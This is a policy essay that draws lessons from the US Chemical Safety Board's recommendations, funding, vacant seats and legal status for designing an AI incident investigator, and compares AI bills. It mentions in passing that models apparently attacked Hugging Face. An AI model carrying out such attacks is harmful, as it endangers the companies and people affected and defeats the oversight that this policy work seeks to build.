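Recipients had satisfied the Chemical Safety Board on 523 of 788 recommendations, or 66%. That is a good result for a body that can't punish anyone, but the figure counts every recommendation equally. For example, after an explosion at a Givaudan Sense Colour plant in Kentucky, the board asked the Corn Refiners Association to warn its members about the reaction that caused it. The board's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* lists this as completed, only months after the final report of May 2026. Sending a warning takes almost no effort, whereas a request that OSHA rewrite a national standard can stay open for decades. The board could therefore have a high adoption rate even if recipients failed to adopt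 its most important recommendations.

The Chemical Safety Board pressures companies mainly through publicity. In August 2025 it criticised Didion Milling for doing nothing about nine recommendations that followed a 2017 explosion at the company's Wisconsin mill. *CSB Updated the Status of 15 Incident Recommendations* (Coyle, 2025) reports that the board upgraded all nine to "acceptable response" the following month. That status means only that the company had a plan, so the work may still have been unfinished. In October 2026 the board tried the same approach with Yenkin-Majestic, a paint and resin maker in Ohio, according to the board's *Media Room*.

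These categories would work well for AI. An outside body could list OpenAI's promise about pausing activities after serious alerts as "open, acceptable response" until the company produced records of staff pausing activities after such alerts. The deadlines would have to be much shorter, since a developer may release several models in 270 days. The outside body would also have to check again later, as the CSB does by periodically surveying recipients to find out whether they still follow its major closed recommendations, according to its *Recommendation Statuses*. Developers change their monitoring software far more often than a refinery changes its valves, so it would make sense to check again with each major new model.

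### The 2002 study of reactive chemicals

The board's most important recommendation that was not adopted is probably its advice on reactive chemicals. Some substances are fairly safe alone but dangerous when mixed, heated or contaminated. In April 1995, workers at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, were blending aluminium powder with sodium hydrosulphite, both of which react with water. Water got into the blender, causing an explosion and fire that killed five people. Neither chemical was on OSHA's list. Unions petitioned OSHA to extend its standard, but the agency took the subject off its agenda in 2001.

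The CSB's 2002 study, *Improving Reactive Hazard Management*, found 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled reactions in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. The accidents killed 108 people, and more than half involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor the EPA's process safety rules covered. The board described its data as limited because no agency collected them systematically, so the true number of accidents was probably higher.

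In more than 90% of the accidents, publicly available literature had already described the hazard, but in many cases no process safety rule required companies to check that literature.

Adding more names to the lists would not have solved the problem. OSHA had chosen the reactive substances rated 3 or 4 on a 0-to-4 instability scale designed to help firefighters. But about 60% of the accidents involved chemicals that had no rating or were rated 0, meaning no special hazard. Many accidents depended on what a plant did with a substance, and the scale rates only the substance itself.

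The board therefore recommended that OSHA extend its standard to dangerous combinations of chemicals and dangerous process conditions. It suggested objective criteria, such as how much heat or toxic gas a reaction would give off. It asked the EPA to make a similar change to protect the public and to seek new authority from Congress if necessary.

A reasonable objection to this was that an owner can check a list in minutes but may need a laboratory to find out how much heat a mixture gives off, and small companies might not know whether the rule applied to them. New Jersey showed that the problem was manageable when it extended its own rules in 2003 to a list of reactive substances and to mixtures containing certain chemical groups, with thresholds that depended on the heat of reaction.

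The federal agencies mostly offered guidance and voluntary partnerships. After the West explosion in 2013, OSHA asked for public comments on covering reactive hazards. It consulted small businesses in 2016 and held a public meeting in 2022, but still has not proposed a rule. The EPA amended its programme in 2017, 2019 and 2024 without adding reactive chemicals, and its 2026 proposal doesn't add them either. The explosions at T2 Laboratories and West both happened after the board suggested a rule. Such a rule might have prevented either accident, depending on where the agencies set the limits and whether anyone enforced them.

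The 180-day duty didn't prevent this because it requires only an answer. An agency can agree that a problem deserves study and then study it for twenty years. For transport accidents, Congress requires more. The transportation secretary must answer the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days and also report to Congress each year on what the department has done about the board's significant recommendations. An AI law could copy this, and could also require a regulator that has accepted a recommendation to publish a proposed rule by a fixed date or explain the delay to Congress. A reluctant regulator could still delay, but the delay would be harder to hide.

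AI legislators may well face a similar recommendation. If an investigator concluded that small models become dangerous when a developer connects them to certain tools, the regulator could no longer rely on its computing threshold alone to decide which models to regulate. It would be tempted to issue guidance, as OSHA did, instead of changing the rule.

### Money and members

The Trump administration has proposed six budgets since 2017, and in each one it asked Congress to give the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) no money. Most federal agencies use their budget request to explain why they need money. The CSB's latest, *Budget Request FY 2027*, is less than a page long and explains the agency's closure as part of a plan to "streamline functions across government".

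Congress has refused every time, though not always by a wide margin. For fiscal 2026, the House voted for $8.2 million and the Senate for $14.4 million. They settled on $14 million, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year. The board received $400,000 less than in each of the previous two years. In *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026), King & Spalding expects the cut to make little difference to companies, because the board can still investigate major accidents. The law firm also notes a standing condition that the EPA's inspector general must serve as the board's.

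The board's seats are even less secure than its budget. Members serve five-year terms. Catherine Sandoval's resignation in July 2025 left only two members, Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson, both nominated by President Biden. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's website still listed only those two on 1 December 2026, and President Trump has not filled the other three seats.

The board can approve reports with only two members, so Safety+Health's description of it as lacking a quorum is misleading. Under the board's regulations, a quorum is normally three members, but if fewer than three are in office, it is however many there are. The two members have continued to approve reports, and in August 2026 they approved the one on the Clairton explosion. From May 2020 to February 2022, Katherine Lemos was the only member and could approve a report alone. A board can work this way, but it loses the benefit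 of several experts who might disagree, and her resignation would have left nobody to vote.

A full board can have serious problems too. In 2013, the EPA's inspector general told Congress that the CSB was withholding records from an inquiry into how it had treated whistleblowers. In January 2015, the chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, and one other member voted to end three unfinished investigations and give the chairman more power, over the objections of the third member present. Moure-Eraso resigned that March after members of Congress from both parties had asked for new leadership. Lemos resigned in 2022, saying the two new members' priorities had eroded her confidence in the board.

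These quarrels weakened the case for independence, because Moure-Eraso's critics could reasonably ask who was supervising the board. An investigator can be independent of regulators and still have oversight. An AI investigator should have an inspector general with full access to its records, and a rule that no member can end an investigation without publishing the reasons.

### Why the industry supports the board

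The companies that the board investigates have helped keep it open. The American Chemistry Council, which represents large chemical makers, and the National Society of Professional Engineers both opposed its closure, according to Construction Reporter's *Future of Chemical Safety Board Appears Uncertain Heading into 2026* (2025). TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site, reports wide support from chemical firms, unions and trade groups, and says companies tend to adopt the board's guidance though the board can't enforce it.

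Companies have good reasons to support the board. Its investigations let plant managers learn from explosions at competitors' plants, and most companies couldn't afford to investigate every accident in the industry themselves. Careful companies also have an interest in preventing accidents at careless ones, because those accidents can bring stricter rules for everyone. And the board is less threatening than a regulator because it can't punish companies.

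The American Chemistry Council's support has limits. The council was among the groups that asked the EPA to take down its public map of chemical hazards. An industry can sincerely want to know why accidents happen and still resist the rules that would follow. AI developers might take a similar position, and legislators should probably accept their support for an investigator without expecting them to back all its recommendations.

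### Longview

CSB investigators reached the Nippon Dynawave Packaging paper mill in Longview, Washington, on 27 May 2026, the day after a tank failure there killed 11 employees. The tank had held white liquor, which mills use to turn wood chips into pulp. Trump had already proposed to Congress that the CSB be closed that autumn.

Sherwood (2026), in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, reports that the White House budget office repeated that the CSB was redundant and added that it was "an unconstitutional independent agency" that interfered with the president's control of the executive branch. House Republicans had proposed to keep the board open but cut its budget by more than 40%.

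The disaster quickly changed the politics of the board's budget. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, the Democrat who represents Longview, sat on the committee considering it. On 3 June, eight days after the accident, the committee adopted her amendment, which added more than $5 million and brought the budget back to $14 million, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026). It was partly luck that the local representative sat on that committee at the time. An investigator whose budget recovers only after a disaster will have trouble keeping experienced staff between disasters.

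Congress has not passed a full-year budget, though the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) confirms the $14 million in the House committee's bill. A temporary law keeps the government running at the previous year's level until 11 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. So in the first week of December, the board had guaranteed funding for only a few more days. Congress will probably extend the temporary funding, as it has before, but managers can't easily hire specialists or sign contracts for laboratory tests when funding is guaranteed for such short periods.

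The investigators have made progress anyway. The Chemical Safety Board's update of 28 August (2026) shows that further inspections in October 2025 and February 2026 also found the thin tank wall that the contractor had warned about. Even then, the company did not inspect the tank from the inside or run it under less demanding conditions.

The update also reports that a problem elsewhere in the mill stopped liquid from leaving the tank while more kept coming in. By 6:22 a.m. the tank was about 90% full. It failed at about 7:09, and liquid at 200°F (93°C) flooded nearby buildings where employees had gathered for their morning meetings. The nearly full tank and the occupied buildings nearby resemble the overfilled tower and the trailers at Texas City, though the board has not yet determined the cause of the failure.

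Nippon Dynawave Packaging (2026) said it was "deeply disappointed" by the update and considered it incomplete. Companies often dislike preliminary findings, and some caution is fair because early accounts of accidents can be wrong. But the measurements of the tank wall don't depend on the final explanation.

The board is also examining whether the regulations were adequate. White liquor is mainly a solution of sodium hydroxide and sodium sulphide in water, and neither chemical is on OSHA's or the EPA's list. The process safety rules therefore probably didn't cover the tank, however much it held. If the investigators confirm this, Longview will be, like West, an accident involving a well-known danger that the lists omitted.

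The greatest threat to the investigation is now that the board may have no members left to approve the final report. In June the board said it hoped to publish the report in 12 to 18 months, according to Kaur, Ramadan and Swanson (2026), in *Longview paper mill implosion*. That means the second half of 2027. The terms of both remaining members end in February 2027, and the Clean Air Act doesn't let members stay on until they are replaced. The board will then be empty unless Trump nominates new members and the Senate confirms them. By making no nominations, the administration could in effect silence the board without persuading Congress to close it.

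An AI law could prevent this fairly easily by letting an AI investigator's members stay on after their terms end until a successor takes office, as members of the National Transportation Safety Board may. The law could also let the senior career investigator publish the facts of a case whenever the board has no members. The conclusions could wait for a new board, but other companies would at least have the evidence.

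### What the Supreme Court changed

Under the Clean Air Act, the president may remove a CSB member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress meant this to protect members from dismissal over an unwelcome finding. The Supreme Court ended this kind of protection for the leaders of independent agencies in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

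A CSB member could argue that the ruling shouldn't apply to the board because, unlike the commission, it doesn't regulate or punish companies. But the board issues subpoenas and has written a binding rule on reporting accidents, so a court might reject that argument. In May 2025, before the ruling, Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the vice chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, a similar body whose members had much the same protection. It would be unwise to design an AI investigator on the assumption that its members can't be fired.

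Congress can still protect an investigator in other ways. A president who can dismiss every member can't repeal the law that created the agency or cancel its duty to investigate and publish. Congress can set deadlines in that law, require the agency to preserve and release evidence, and require it to notify Congress whenever the White House asks to change a report. It can also reserve some seats for nominees of the other party. None of these measures would stop a president from leaving the seats empty, so the power of career staff to publish facts matters more than it did before the ruling.

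### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The federal government has already tried an independent investigator for computer security. In 2021, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create the Cyber Safety Review Board, which it did in February 2022. The National Transportation Safety Board was the model, but the review board's members were part-time and came from government agencies and private companies. No law established it, and it could not subpoena anyone.

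Its best work was a 2024 report on Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board found that a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft had let the hackers succeed, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft cooperated, accepted responsibility, and later tied part of its executives' pay to security. So an investigator can find the management causes of a digital accident, and a large technology company may respond seriously even to an investigator with no power over it.

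But Microsoft could have refused to answer questions. It sold a great deal of software to the government and had an embarrassing breach to explain, so refusing would have been damaging. A developer with fewer public contracts might have refused. The department had asked Congress in 2023 to establish the board in law and give it a limited subpoena power, but Congress did neither.

The board also did not control its own agenda. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies, but the department had it start with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. Some members worked for competitors of companies the board might investigate, and had to withdraw from those cases.

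In January 2025, the new administration used a memo to dismiss the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone companies, and never published a report on it. The CSB, by contrast, has survived six attempts to close it because Congress would have to agree.

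### How the AI proposals compare

Several people have proposed a body to investigate AI accidents, or a law that might create one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended an independent investigation agency in its 2024 paper *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. The agency would look for the root causes of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations, much like the transport boards that CSET had studied. The paper's summary leaves the practical details open. The table compares it with the FRONTIER Act and the two existing models:

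| | CSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | CSET's plan, in summary | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order | Left open | Act of Congress, if passed |
| Power to demand evidence | Subpoenas, site entry, testimony under oath | None | Left open | None for investigating incidents |
| Funding | $14 million in fiscal 2026 | From the department's budget | Left open | None provided |
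| Appointments | President, with the Senate's consent | Homeland Security officials | Left open | Under Secretary chosen by the commerce secretary |
| Duty to answer recommendations | EPA and Labor Department, within 180 days | None | Left open | None |

The FRONTIER Act has strong reporting requirements but weak means of checking whether a report is complete. The new Under Secretary who would receive the reports would have no power to subpoena records, question staff or inspect a developer's systems. The Commerce Secretary would have to decide whether to suspend a dangerous model based largely on information from the developer or the auditors and verifiers it pays. If the bill had been law in July, OpenAI could still have set the limits of METR and Redwood Research's inquiry.

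The Under Secretary would also be a poor choice to run independent investigations. The commerce secretary could appoint and dismiss this official without Senate approval, and the official would run the regime whose failures an investigation might expose. Congress could leave the reporting duties with the Under Secretary and amend the bill to create a separate investigator with the CSB's powers. GovAI's recommended requirement for independent investigations would need something like this, because a duty to investigate has little value if the company can refuse to show the investigator its records.

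The Hugging Face breach led to more calls for such a body. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported in September that experts wanted Congress to create a new federal investigative agency, and quoted the argument that "luck is no substitute for the law". This is a reasonable response to a breach that could have done much more harm, but the agency's powers, funding and appointments would depend on the law Congress wrote.

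A bipartisan bill introduced in November would go further by creating a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Establishing the board by statute would correct the weakness that ended the Cyber Safety Review Board. Covering both subjects also makes sense, because a single board could start work before anyone knew whether a person, a company or a model was to blame. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell at first whose models had attacked it. Serious cyberattacks are also common enough to keep a permanent staff busy, while AI accidents alone might not be.

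Besides a statute, the board would need subpoena power, the right to preserve and test models, full-time members or staff who don't work for the industry, and a rule requiring agencies to respond to its recommendations.

The Secure AI Development Act, introduced in the Senate on 21 July 2026, appears to have a narrower aim. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill's purpose as improving "the tracking and processing" of AI security and safety incidents and risks. A 2024 Senate bill with the same stated purpose would have had federal agencies add AI flaws to their existing databases and set up a voluntary record of incidents, but it would not have created an investigator. If the new bill follows that approach, it could help officials notice similar failures at several companies, but someone else would have to investigate the causes.

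None of these bills is likely to become law this year. By mid-September the House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills that its committees had approved over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bills lapse in January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The sponsors could use the delay to decide how to pay for an investigator. One option is a fee on large developers, set by law, that the agency could spend without waiting for a yearly budget. Federal bank regulators are already funded in a similar way. An agency with its own income is less accountable to Congress, and a fee that depended on the companies' goodwill would create a new conflict of interest. But $14 million a year is a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing, and a fixed fee would let investigators begin a two-year inquiry knowing they had the money to finish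 it.
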